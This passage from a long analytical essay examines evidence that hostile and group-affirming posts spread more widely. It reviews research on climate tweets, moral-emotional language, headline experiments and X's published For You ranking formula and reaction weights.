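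Comparing tweets by the same author removes much of this distortion. Requiring three tweets per author also helps, because it excludes people who made the list with a single tweet, although it removed 239 of the activists' 500 tweets and 372 of the sceptics'. But the lasso shrinks author effects along with all the others, so some differences between authors may still appear in the model as effects of their tweets' features.

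Comparing an author's tweets within the list doesn't solve the problem either, because the ones with few retweets are still missing. For example, an author might reach 2,000 people with each tweet and have a sharing rate that doubles with rudeness, from 2% or 6% for polite tweets to 4% or 12% for rude ones. All the rude tweets would pass the 66-retweet threshold, but half of the polite ones would fail. The polite tweets on the list would have a rate of 6%, against an average of 8% for the rude ones, so the doubling would look like an increase of a third. Selecting on popularity can therefore create a false effect or hide most of a real one, and the published results aren't enough to tell how far it did either.

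The article also gives no confidence intervals for the effects. As an illustration, suppose that one in five of the 128 sceptic tweets was uncivil, and that a tweet one standard deviation above the average was about 50% more viral than the average. A simple comparison that found uncivil tweets 16% more viral would then have a 95% confidence interval of about −2% to +38%. The true uncertainty may be larger or smaller, but the effects of incivility, calls to action and hypocrisy are too close to rank with confidence, since they are within six percentage points of each other.

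### Whether the viral themes repel the other side

Xia and colleagues argue that movement tweets among activists and uncivil tweets among sceptics both strengthen emotional ties within the group and keep outsiders away. They have some evidence for stronger ties, since people inside each group were more willing to share such tweets, although sharing a tweet doesn't necessarily mean feeling closer to the person who posted it. They have no evidence that the tweets keep outsiders away, because the scores cover only a tweet's main group. Van Eck notes that Xia and colleagues reached their conclusion about exposure to the opposing camp "by reasoning".

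Both camps shared a few of the same tweets, but only nine had more than ten retweets in each camp. The only pattern the researchers could see was that sceptics retweeted activists' footage or reports of protests that went badly or looked extreme, such as arrests or protesters burying their heads in the sand. They suspect that the two sides interpreted these tweets differently. *Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (2025) describes a similar split in trending topics from 2021 to 2023, many of them German. The left-leaning camp viewed climate protests favourably, while the right-leaning camp stressed the illegal acts of "climate terrorists". A tweet that both sides share for opposite reasons could well add to their hostility, but it doesn't fit premise 1, because neither side is put off sharing it.

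Accusations of hypocrisy fit the researchers' interpretation less well. In *Growing polarisation around climate change on social media*, Falkenberg, Galeazzi and colleagues (2022) studied tweets about the UN climate conferences from 2014 to 2021. Political hypocrisy was a prominent theme among the tweets that people on the opposite side retweeted most. Both climate campaigners and sceptics made these accusations, over things such as private jets, diesel cars and new fossil-fuel projects. So hypocrisy, one of the three themes that raised virality among sceptics in 2019, also spread unusually well between the two sides.

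Measuring each tweet's virality in the opposing camp wouldn't have shown whether it repelled that camp. So little spread between the camps that a dull tweet about solar panels would probably have scored close to zero among sceptics, just like a video of a march. Someone who scrolls past a tweet may be angered by it or may not care. Replies would have been more informative, but the researchers excluded them.

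Other studies suggest that the two camps do have hostile contact, mostly outside retweets. Tyagi, Babcock and colleagues (2020) found in *Polarizing Tweets on Climate Change* that people who accepted human-caused climate change and people who doubted it seldom retweeted each other but often mentioned each other, possibly to call out or malign the other side. Bassolas and colleagues found the same difference between retweets and mentions, and report that the mentions were often antagonistic. A test of repulsion would require tracing the antagonism to a particular kind of tweet, which neither study did.

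There is less evidence that climate content on social media polarises people than that they are already polarised. *Social Media, Political Polarization, and Climate Change* (Esteve-del-Valle, 2025) reviewed 27 studies published up to the end of 2021. Of the 19 that looked at how people interacted, 12 found polarisation. Of the eight that looked at the effects of seeing climate content, one found it, three found none and four were inconclusive. Those eight covered topics such as getting news from social media and responding to photographs, so they don't refute a claim about insults or march videos. In one of them, pictures of climate solutions were less polarising for sceptics. Xia and colleagues found that offering solutions made no difference to a tweet's virality among activists.

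### The same debate at other times

A similar contrast between attacks on personalities and calls for action appeared on Twitter ten months before Xia and colleagues collected their data on the Nobel announcement. Tyagi and colleagues studied the weeks around the UN climate conference of December 2018 and sorted users by their hashtags, not by whom they retweeted. Doubters' most frequent words included "private", as in private jets, and "sanders", for the US senator Bernie Sanders. Those who accepted human-caused climate change more often used words such as "need" and "action".

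In the data that Falkenberg and colleagues analysed, only three of the 300 most-retweeted accounts at the 2015 Paris conference belonged to the sceptical minority, compared with 56 at the 2021 Glasgow conference. Sceptical tweets had become much more common in 2019, peaking during the global climate strikes that September.

*Quantifying the structure of controversial discussions with unsupervised methods* (Kolic, Aguirre-López and colleagues, 2022) covers the debate from March to December 2019, using 41.8 million tweets. The number of sceptics retweeting each week rose from about 24,000 to about 56,000 around the time of the strikes. Xia and colleagues began collecting tweets less than two weeks after the strikes ended, when pictures of large marches were topical and sceptics were unusually active. Both could have affected what people were willing to share.

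Kolic and colleagues also found that the camps remained stable even though their active members changed from week to week. Of everyone active in a camp in either of two successive weeks, fewer than 10% were active in both. The people who shared march videos in mid-October may have taken little part in the debate by December, and nobody has repeated the virality estimates for those who replaced them.

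The tone of the argument also varied with events. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that doubters became more hostile when global temperatures were unusual and during major storms, while believers became less hostile towards doubters when temperatures were unusual. In a fortnight with different news, sceptics might have had more or less incivility to share and been more or less receptive to it.

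*AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) found that happier posts had less than half the odds of drawing any traceable retweets (odds ratio 0.46, 95% interval 0.23 to 0.90). This seems to conflict with the success of enthusiastic march tweets in 2019, but the researchers could not match many of the retweet records to their source. The study also counted retweets but not exposures, so happier posts may have drawn fewer retweets because fewer people saw them.

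## Whether hostile and group-affirming content draws more reactions elsewhere

Xia and colleagues studied tweets on one subject over thirteen days. Activists' tweets that criticised the out-group did barely better than their other tweets, and sceptics' did worse. Much larger studies of American politics found that posts about opponents get far more shares than other posts. Most of those studies, however, counted shares without data on how many people saw each post. Researchers who controlled what people saw have mostly measured clicks or time spent, and their results are more mixed.

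### Posts that name the other side

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. They counted the words in each post that referred to either political side, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "far-right". They then estimated how shares changed with each additional word of this kind, allowing for the account's follower count and any links, pictures or videos.

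| Posts by | Platform | Shares per out-group word | Shares per in-group word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | Twitter | +46% | +10% |
| Liberal news outlets | Facebook | +57% | 0 |
| Conservative news outlets | Twitter | +29% | +23% |
| Conservative news outlets | Facebook | +35% | +37% |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | +113% | −25% |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | +58% | +2% |
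| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | +180% | −15% |
| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | +65% | +20% |

On average, each out-group word was associated with 67% more shares, and each negative-emotion word with only 14% more. In-group words made no significant difference. The results varied considerably, however, and for conservative outlets on Facebook, in-group words were associated with as large an increase as out-group words.

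A post can also mention an out-group without being hostile. One of the most-shared Facebook posts from the liberal outlets announced that President Trump had been impeached, which names an opponent without insulting anyone. The evidence for hostility comes from Facebook's reaction buttons. Each out-group word roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions, while in-group words raised "love" reactions by 57%. But out-group words also drew many more "haha" reactions, and Rathje and colleagues had no data on who was reacting, so some of the anger may have come from the politicians' opponents.

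The bigger difficulty is that the 67% may partly reflect exposure. Posts about opponents would get 67% more shares without being any more viral if Facebook showed them to 67% more people. Something like this could have happened, because Facebook had announced that it would give more weight to comments and reactions, and posts about the out-group drew plenty of both. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much the platforms' ranking contributed. Anyone who takes the 67% as support for premise 1 and then adds the effect of ranking may be counting the ranking twice.

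The same problem affects research on links to news. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) matched 95,282 articles from four US and UK sites with 579 million posts, and reported that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. If the sites gave their most negative stories the most prominent positions, more people would have seen those stories and had the chance to share them.

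### Moral-emotional words and the letters X, Y and Z

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It classed a word as moral-emotional if it appeared in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words. "Hate" qualified, but not "duty", which is only moral, or "fear", which is only emotional. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, and the figure was similar for all three topics.

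The moral-emotional words linked to more retweets were not always hostile. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, which were mostly supportive, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. In the tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with 31% more retweets, and positive words had no significant effect.

Brady and colleagues also compared retweets from the author's own political side with retweets from the other side, which comes close to testing premise 1. They estimated each user's leaning from the accounts that user followed. Moral-emotional words increased retweets more on the author's own side for gun control (by 20%) and climate change (by 34%), with no clear difference for same-sex marriage. So this wording seems to spread best among people who already agree. The comparison doesn't show whether it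 repels anyone else, because many people on the other side may never have seen the tweets.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tried the method on six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. Before they added control variables, such as the author's follower count, moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in two collections, fewer in the one about the #MeToo movement, and had no clear effect in the other three. Only two collections contained enough information to repeat the original controls. After these were added, moral-emotional words still predicted more retweets in the collection about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election, but no longer did in the one about COVID-19.

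They then counted how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. This deliberately absurd measure predicted more retweets in four of the six collections. In five of the six, it also fitted the data better on its own than the number of moral-emotional words did. With so many tweets, even a meaningless difference between popular and unpopular ones can pass a significance test, and the researcher's choice of controls or treatment of extreme values can change the result.

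The original team replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They published their analysis plan in advance, repeated the study on 849,266 messages and found a 15% increase per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an increase of 12%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 19%. This is good evidence that the association is real, though smaller than first reported. It does not resolve Burton and colleagues' more basic objection that correlations in this kind of data cannot establish why people share things.

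Experiments are better suited to that question. In five experiments with 2,498 participants, Brady and Van Bavel found that including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more inclined to share them. Differences in how often a platform shows each message cannot explain this result. However, the participants only stated an intention to share, which is easier than actually sharing a message with friends.

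The effect may also depend on the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, reports that moral-emotional wording spread widely when people framed an issue as a matter of individual behaviour. The effect was weaker for questions of governance, and in some analyses it reversed.

### Headlines shown at random

The best large-scale data on reactions that also record how many people saw each item come from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, its editors routinely wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random, and recorded how many people saw and clicked each one.

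*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines that Upworthy had displayed over 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so each negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 displays.

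The trials randomised whole headlines, which often differed in more than one word. In one trial, a headline about a woman raped at work whose boss tries to silence her got a click rate of 0.92%. Another headline for the same story, which asked readers who support the troops for twelve minutes of their time, got 0.21%. The first headline also explained what the story was about, so its darker tone may not account for the whole difference. Averaging over thousands of trials reduces this problem but may not remove it, because editors who write darker headlines might also write more specific ones.

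Some of these findings fit poorly with the research on sharing. Headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks, and negative words raised clicks less when moral words accompanied them. Words linked to sadness raised clicks and words linked to fear lowered them, while the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clicking differs from sharing because it is private, while sharing tells other people something about the person who shares. If so, anger and moral language may increase engagement mainly when people have an audience, and a feed trained on clicks would favour different posts from one trained on shares.

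*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* used 43,932 headlines from the same archive to separate the effects of negativity and group identity. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, and identity language alone raised it by 5.9%. The two together raised it by 9.9%, which is close to the sum of the separate effects. The target of the negativity mattered much more, since negativity about an out-group raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about an in-group.

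That 14.1% is probably the most direct support for premise 1 from any study that controlled exposure. But the Upworthy archive contains only totals for each headline, with no data on who clicked, so deciding which groups were out-groups requires an assumption about the site's typical visitor.

Upworthy may also be an unusual site. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* pools more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms and finds that negative language had no effect on engagement on average. It helped on some sites and hurt on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the sites explained the pattern. Five experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the effect depends on readers' goals. People who wanted credible information took negative wording as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while for people looking for enjoyment it could make a headline more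 appealing. Social media users may be more like the second group. But the tests concerned negative language in general, so they do not rule out that people engage more with bad news about their opponents.

### Taking hostile posts out of the feed

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, changed what people saw in their own feeds, rather than the headlines on a news site. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube agreed to install a browser extension that tracked their activity. For six weeks, the researchers used the extension to hide toxic content (rude, disrespectful or hostile material) from randomly chosen users.

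Hiding toxic content reduced the time people spent on the platforms, the number of advertisements they saw and other measures of engagement. It also made their own posts less toxic, which matters for feedback loops. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity provokes curiosity, and that engaging content does not necessarily make people better off. Companies that sell advertising therefore have a commercial reason to leave at least some hostile material in place.

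This is strong evidence that hostile content helps keep people on a platform, but premise 1 is about individual posts. Someone could spend ten minutes reading a nasty argument without sharing any of it. The definition of toxicity also has no group element, so it covers a rude comment about a stranger's cooking but not a polite video of a march.

Kalra (2025) provides some evidence about sharing from a much larger experiment, with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Some users received randomly chosen posts instead of the usual ranked feed. The study defined "toxic" posts as hateful content aimed at minority groups, which is closer to out-group hostility than general rudeness is. The random feed cut exposure to these posts by 27% and overall use of the platform by 35%, but the people who received it shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts.

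The drop in use doesn't show that people wanted hateful posts, because a random feed is also worse at finding other things they like, such as cricket clips. The sharing result is more informative. It suggests that some users were willing to share hateful posts whether or not an algorithm had selected them, which fits premise 1 as a claim about people rather than software. Testing the premise fully would also require knowing how often the same users shared harmless posts shown to them at random.

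### Solidarity in wartime Ukraine

Most of this research uses American data from a period of intense party rivalry. *Social Identity Correlates Of Social Media Engagement* (2024), by Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, instead examines Ukraine before and after the Russian invasion of February 2022. It covers 1.6 million posts from Ukrainian news pages on Facebook and Twitter and another 149,000 tweets from users in Ukraine.

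After Russia invaded Ukraine, news posts expressing solidarity with Ukrainians drew 92% more engagement on Facebook than similar posts had before, and 68% more on Twitter. Engagement with posts expressing hostility towards Russia rose 1% on Facebook and did not change significantly on Twitter. The popular posts included patriotic slogans and accounts of military heroism.

Like the American counts, these don't show how many people saw each post. A wartime surge in news reading probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because it should have raised engagement with hostile posts too. The platforms' ranking may have favoured solidarity, or editors may have published so many attacks on Russia that readers tired of them.

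The figures compare each kind of post with its own earlier performance, not with neutral posts or with each other. If hostile posts about Russia already drew many reactions in 2021, they would still do so after a gain of 1%. The Ukrainian data do show that posts affirming one's own group can become much more engaging in a short time without a matching rise for hostile posts, even when the out-group is an invading army.

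### Hostility or group identity

Group identity seems to draw reactions in more settings than hostility does. It raised clicks on Upworthy even in headlines without negative language, accounts for the posts that became popular in Ukraine, and is consistent with the march tweets that did best among climate activists. American posts about opponents also concern identity, whether or not they are hostile. Hostility seems to increase reactions further when it has a suitable target, as the difference between 14.1% and 1.6% suggests. Negativity without a target has a less consistent effect, with a small advantage on Upworthy and no average effect across 398 platforms.

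The toxic-content experiment is the main reason not to attribute everything to identity, since it dealt with hostility of any kind. Hostility may hold people's attention while identity makes them want to share, but this is a guess, because no study here measured both attention and sharing for the same posts with known exposure.

The type of identity content that does best appears to depend on circumstances. Tweets by members of Congress, where the two parties compete for the same voters, did better when they named opponents and worse when they named their own side. In Ukraine, content expressing solidarity did better. A system trained on engagement might therefore favour attacks in one country and patriotic slogans in another, with no change to its code.

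The first half of premise 1, about content that binds a group, has reasonable support, although the experiments that controlled exposure measured clicks and stated intentions more often than real shares. The second half, about repelling the other side, has very little support because hardly anyone has measured repulsion. Content can also bind a group without repelling the other side. For example, a post about Ukrainian heroism might unite Ukrainians who disagree about domestic politics, so whether it divides people depends on who else is in the audience.

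Even a small advantage per exposure could matter if a system keeps acting on it. In the earlier example of two kinds of post, each round's exposure depended on the last round's reactions. Under that rule, headlines with a 14.1% advantage in click rate would go from half of the exposure to 79% in ten rounds, while headlines with a 2.3% advantage would reach 56%.

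## What an engagement-trained feed is built to predict

A small advantage per exposure can build up only if the ranking system rewards reactions per exposure (premise 2). The best evidence about what a large platform does comes from X, which has published much of the code behind its For You feed, a mix of posts from followed accounts and strangers. X announced the first release of the current system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). It updated the code on 15 May and added the weight given to each kind of reaction on 13 August.

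### The formula

In the code's introductory file, X (2026) gives a post's score as a weighted sum of predictions. Written out for viewer u and post i, it is

score(u, i) = Σ w_a × P(a | u sees i)

The sum is over the actions a that a viewer might take, such as liking, replying or reporting. P(a | u sees i) is the estimated probability that viewer u takes action a if the feed shows them post i, and w_a is the weight X gives to that action. Unwelcome reactions, such as reports, have negative weights.

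A model called Phoenix takes in the viewer's past reactions and a candidate post, and returns a probability for each action. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, and X adapted it from xAI's Grok-1 language model. X's file lists 15 actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, while Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, counts 31 scores in the version from early December. The counts may differ because some predictions have a weight of zero and because X keeps changing the code.

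The formula does not include the number of likes or reposts a post already has. A post with 12 likes can outrank one with 12,000 if the viewer is more likely to react to it. The formula therefore does not directly reward popularity, contrary to a common complaint about engagement ranking, although popularity can affect the result in other ways.

### Learning from logged exposures

The model learns its probabilities from logged exposures. Each record lists the viewer, the post, and whether the viewer took each possible action.

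The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, as with the cascades. For a batch of very similar exposures, the best prediction is the number of reposts divided by the number of exposures. In the earlier example, the model would predict 1% for the post that 1,000 of 100,000 people shared and 5% for the post that 100 of 2,000 shared. The first post's larger total doesn't raise its prediction, because the log also includes the 99,000 people who didn't share it.

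This is close to the virality score that Xia and colleagues estimated for climate tweets. They modelled the chance that user u reposts tweet T as α_u × r_T, the user's activity times the tweet's virality. If a feed gave weight only to reposts and its model had learned exactly this rule, it would show every viewer the available posts in order of virality, because α_u is the same for every post a given viewer might see.

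X's feed differs from this imaginary one because it also rewards other reactions, and because its predictions can depend on both the viewer and the post, which makes the score more like a personalised virality. Suppose activists repost a march video 4% of the time and sceptics never do, while both groups repost a sunset photo 2.5% of the time. If the groups are the same size, the video averages 2%, so a single ranking for everyone would put the sunset first. A personalised ranking would put the video first for activists and the sunset first for sceptics.

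Even reports from sceptics would do the video little harm among activists. Antipov (2026) writes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted.

No two exposures are identical, so the model has to generalise from similar viewers and posts, and its predictions can be wrong. The log is also biased because it covers only posts that the feed showed. X restricts the data further by counting negative reactions only when the post appeared in the person's home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in order to report it should therefore affect its ranking less than people who report it after seeing it in their feeds.

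### What X's weights are

Many web pages mix the current weights with those that Twitter published in 2023. Antipov, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Social Media Today (summarising a Business Insider analysis) give the same August 2026 values for likes, replies, copied links and reports. Antipov and Social Media Today both give a repost a weight of 1.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
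| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Send by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 |
| General negative feedback | −74 | not listed |
| "Not interested" | not listed | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | not listed | −58.8 |
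| Block the author | not listed | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The positive 2023 values come from Social Media Today and the negative ones from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website about the old formula, some of the confusion arose because the main code Twitter released in 2023 contained placeholder zeros, while the real values were in a separate repository.

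The reply weight has caused the most disagreement. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relayed a reading of the 2023 files that made a reply worth 27 retweets, not 13.5. The higher figure may come from an earlier version of the file, or from counting in likes, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like. In the current system the base weight is 5, but X adds 15 for original posts when the viewer and the poster follow each other. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called this a "15x boost", according to 404 Media, but if the published numbers are right, it multiplies the reply term by four.

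X has continued to adjust the weights. Mick reports that by early December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved in several steps to −55.72, while the weight for reporting a post was still −234. The weight for copying a link was still 20, which was now about 28 times the weight for a like, down from 40 times.

### Two posts compared

Suppose the model expects a viewer to like either of two posts with a probability of 4% and to repost either with a probability of 0.5%. It gives post A a 0.2% chance of a reply and post B a 0.8% chance. With the August weights, and leaving out all other actions, the scores are

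A: (0.5 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.005) + (5 × 0.002) = 0.020 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.035

B: (0.5 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.005) + (5 × 0.008) = 0.020 + 0.005 + 0.040 = 0.065

B scores almost twice as high because six more people in a thousand would reply. To match B's score through likes alone, A would need a predicted like rate of 10% instead of 4%. Under the 2023 reply weight of 13.5, B's lead would have been larger, with a score of 0.133 against A's 0.052.

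The formula treats all replies alike, so if B's extra replies were insults, they would raise its score as much as thank-you notes would, unless the model also predicted some negative reaction. About one extra report for every 7,800 similar viewers would be enough to cancel B's lead of 0.03, since 0.03 divided by 234 is about 0.00013. But those reports would have to come from people like this viewer, and people who enjoy a quarrel with the other side may not want to report it.

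The example leaves out viewing time, which could matter more than any term in it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. The contribution also depends on how the model scales its predictions, so the walk-through warns against just multiplying the weight by the number of seconds. That calculation would give 0.04 for ten seconds, as much as all of B's predicted replies.

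### Why a weight is not an exchange rate

In X's ranking formula, the weights for reports and likes are multiplied by the predicted chance that the current viewer will report or like the post. Past reports and likes are not part of the sum, though each new report becomes one more record for the model to learn from. X's developers added an explanation of this to the code on 14 August because, after the August release, many people had divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

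Reports also need a large weight to have any influence because they are so rare. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth that of a like. So for a post with average chances of both, the report term is less than half the size of the like term (468/1,000 = 0.468). If the viewer has a 4% chance of liking the post, the like term adds 0.020 and the report term subtracts less than 0.0094.

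How much an action affects the order of a feed depends on its weight and on how much its predicted probability varies between posts. Suppose the predicted chance of copying the link ranges from 0.01% to 0.05% among the candidates, and the chance of a like ranges from 1% to 6%. Copied links can separate two posts' scores by at most 20 × 0.0004, or 0.008. Likes can separate them by up to 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, about three times as much, even though a like has one-fortieth of the weight.

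A higher score also doesn't translate directly into a larger audience. X selects 50 posts for a request and shows 35, so a post's score can rise considerably without the post being shown. The 2023 code boosted the scores of paying subscribers' tweets, but the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the tweets' reach could have risen by less than a factor of two or by more than a factor of four, depending on the user and the tweet.

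Inferring premise 3 from a table of weights is therefore risky. A system that gives copied links a weight of 20 might reward useful recipes more than political attacks, or the reverse. Which it rewards more depends on how people react to each kind of post and how well the model predicts those reactions.

### How popularity gets back in

Popularity can influence the predictions if the model receives reaction counts as inputs. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, says that Phoenix receives them. If a post has 100 likes when one person sees it and 500 when another sees it two hours later, the model may make different predictions. X's introductory file mentions a component that fetches engagement counts for candidate posts. But it also says the company has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", and it describes the ranking model's inputs as the viewer's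 context and the candidate posts. The counts may therefore go to the model, or only to other rules in the system.

When a model uses like counts as an input, a post can score higher because it has already been shown more. Suppose one post has 500 likes from 50,000 exposures, a rate of 1%, and another has 50 likes from 1,000, a rate of 5%. A model given likes but not exposures will probably score the first post higher, because posts with more likes usually had higher like rates in its training data. If it is also given the number of exposures, it can learn to use the rate instead.

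Viewers also see the counts under each post. If seeing thousands of likes makes people more likely to add their own, an accurate model has to account for that. Removing the counts from the model's inputs would leave this effect in place and make the predictions worse, unless the platform also hid the counts from users.

Popularity matters most directly before scoring. For each request, X narrows millions of posts to a few thousand candidates and doesn't score the rest, even those the viewer would have enjoyed. One part of the system supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, so an author with a million followers starts in far more candidate pools than an author with a hundred. The model finds other candidates by comparing a numerical summary of the viewer with summaries of posts. Mick reports that a post's first like opens another route by which strangers can find it, and its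 32nd like opens one more.

Facebook's candidate pool can also favour popular posts. Meta says the pool for each person's feed includes new posts and older ones with new activity. A post that keeps attracting comments can therefore return to the pool after posts without new activity have dropped out.

X also has a rule that works against popularity. In the August version, the system could move one post up to around the 15th or 16th position in a feed if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, according to Mick, authors with up to 50,000 followers could benefit, but early likes helped decide which new post was moved up.

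Engagement counts can also lower a post's position. Mick found a rule in the December code that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X had labelled the rule "negativity" and left it switched off. Its engineers seem to suspect that people often repost things they don't like, which would make reposts an unreliable sign of approval.

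### Whether other rules outweigh the score

Premise 2 could still fail if rules outside the formula usually decided the order. X applies several adjustments after adding up the predictions. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts by accounts the viewer follows. A last step reorders the results to spread out similar posts.

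These rules change the order of posts, but the ranking still depends on predicted engagement. If post B came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.065 to about 0.049, still well above the 0.035 of post A, an original post from a followed account. If the viewer followed B's author, B would score about 0.041 as that author's second post in the feed and 0.028 as the third, which would rank it below A.

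Rules aimed at particular content could make more difference. X runs a separate visibility system that can hide a post or put a warning in front of it, with stricter checks for posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The labels Antipov lists include abuse, incitement to hatred and violent speech. According to Mick, if X labels a post as insulting people, it never appears in the For You feed of anyone who doesn't follow its author.

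X has also begun to label posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. According to its description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's rank. Mick thinks this rule was probably in force by December but could not confirm it, because the public code does not include the last switch.

If these labels were accurate, they would remove much of the advantage that crude abuse has among strangers, but they wouldn't affect posts like the Alberta march video. The filters also have exceptions for followers, who are most likely to share an attack on the other side. So premise 2 seems to hold on X for most political posts that stay within the rules.

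### Facebook's weights and what Meta discloses

Facebook had used a similar formula for years before X published its own. In 2018 it reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to comments and reactions. The Washington Post later obtained internal documents about the system. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Post's findings, describes how the company changed the weights on emojis, videos and subject matter over several years.

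In 2020, the weight of a reshare was cut from 30 times that of a like to 1.5 times. In a formula like X's, a 0.2% chance of a reshare would have added as much to a post's score as a 6% chance of a like before the cut, but only as much as a 0.3% chance afterwards. A post that depended on reshares could therefore lose most of its advantage even if users' behaviour and the model's accuracy stayed the same.

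Meta now publishes an explanation of how Facebook's feed works, but it is far less specific than X's code. According to Meta, Facebook gathers the available posts, considers thousands of signals about each, and predicts what the person will find most interesting. Some signals are deliberate actions, such as liking a post or joining a group, and Facebook infers others from people's behaviour. This supports the general claim that the feed ranks posts by personal predictions, but no current weights are available for repeating the comparison of posts A and B on Facebook.

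### What X's code leaves out

The published weights are only half of the formula, and the other half is in the trained model. After the 2023 release, an anonymous software developer told Fortune (Robison, 2023) that the "actual magic" was in machine-learning models that Twitter had not included. In May 2026, X released a small pre-trained version of Phoenix, and in August it released the code it uses to train and run the production model, with artificial data for outsiders to experiment on. But without the records of real exposures, outsiders can't use that code to reproduce the predictions that real users' feeds depend on.

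The shift to a single large model has also made the code less informative about politics. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that earlier versions contained visible references to Elon Musk's posts and to Republican and Democratic ones. It argues that biases towards right-wing extremist content and conspiracy theories are now inside the model, which has learned that posts with many reactions are likely to interest others. That is a reasonable worry about a system trained on reactions, but it is still a hypothesis, because the ranking code alone can't show what the model has learned.

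It is also hard to be sure that X runs exactly the code it publishes. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* noted of the older system that a company can test different weights on different users or regions. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to open the whole codebase and invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched it. Such a check would show whether the published formula is the one in use, but not whether Phoenix predicts more replies to an insult than to a joke, or how often either one reaches the top of a user's feed.

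## What engagement-ranked feeds amplify, and what that does to people

X's published code shows how its feed combines predicted reactions, but not which posts the predictions favour. To find out, researchers have collected people's feeds and compared them with what the same people would have seen in newest-first order. These audits bear on premise 3, that the most heavily weighted reactions are ones that polarising content draws. Testing premise 5, that seeing such content drives people apart, requires experiments in which researchers change people's feeds and then ask about their feelings and opinions. Premise 3 can hold without premise 5, because a feed can become angrier without its readers changing their minds.

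### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension copied ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed while an overlay hid them from view. Participants then rated these tweets, shuffled together with the ten newest from accounts they followed. For political tweets, they rated partisan lean, hostility and their own feelings about each side.

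Political tweets in the ranked feed were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than those in the newest-first feed, and more hostile to an out-group by the same amount. Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the ranked feed would be more hostile than about 59% of political tweets in the newest-first feed, and the average tweet of any kind would be angrier than about 68% of all tweets there.

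GPT-4, a language model, gave similar ratings when the researchers asked it the same questions about the tweets, so the participants' own politics are less likely to have produced the result. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 56% of them were Democrats, but the differences in partisanship and hostility held for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

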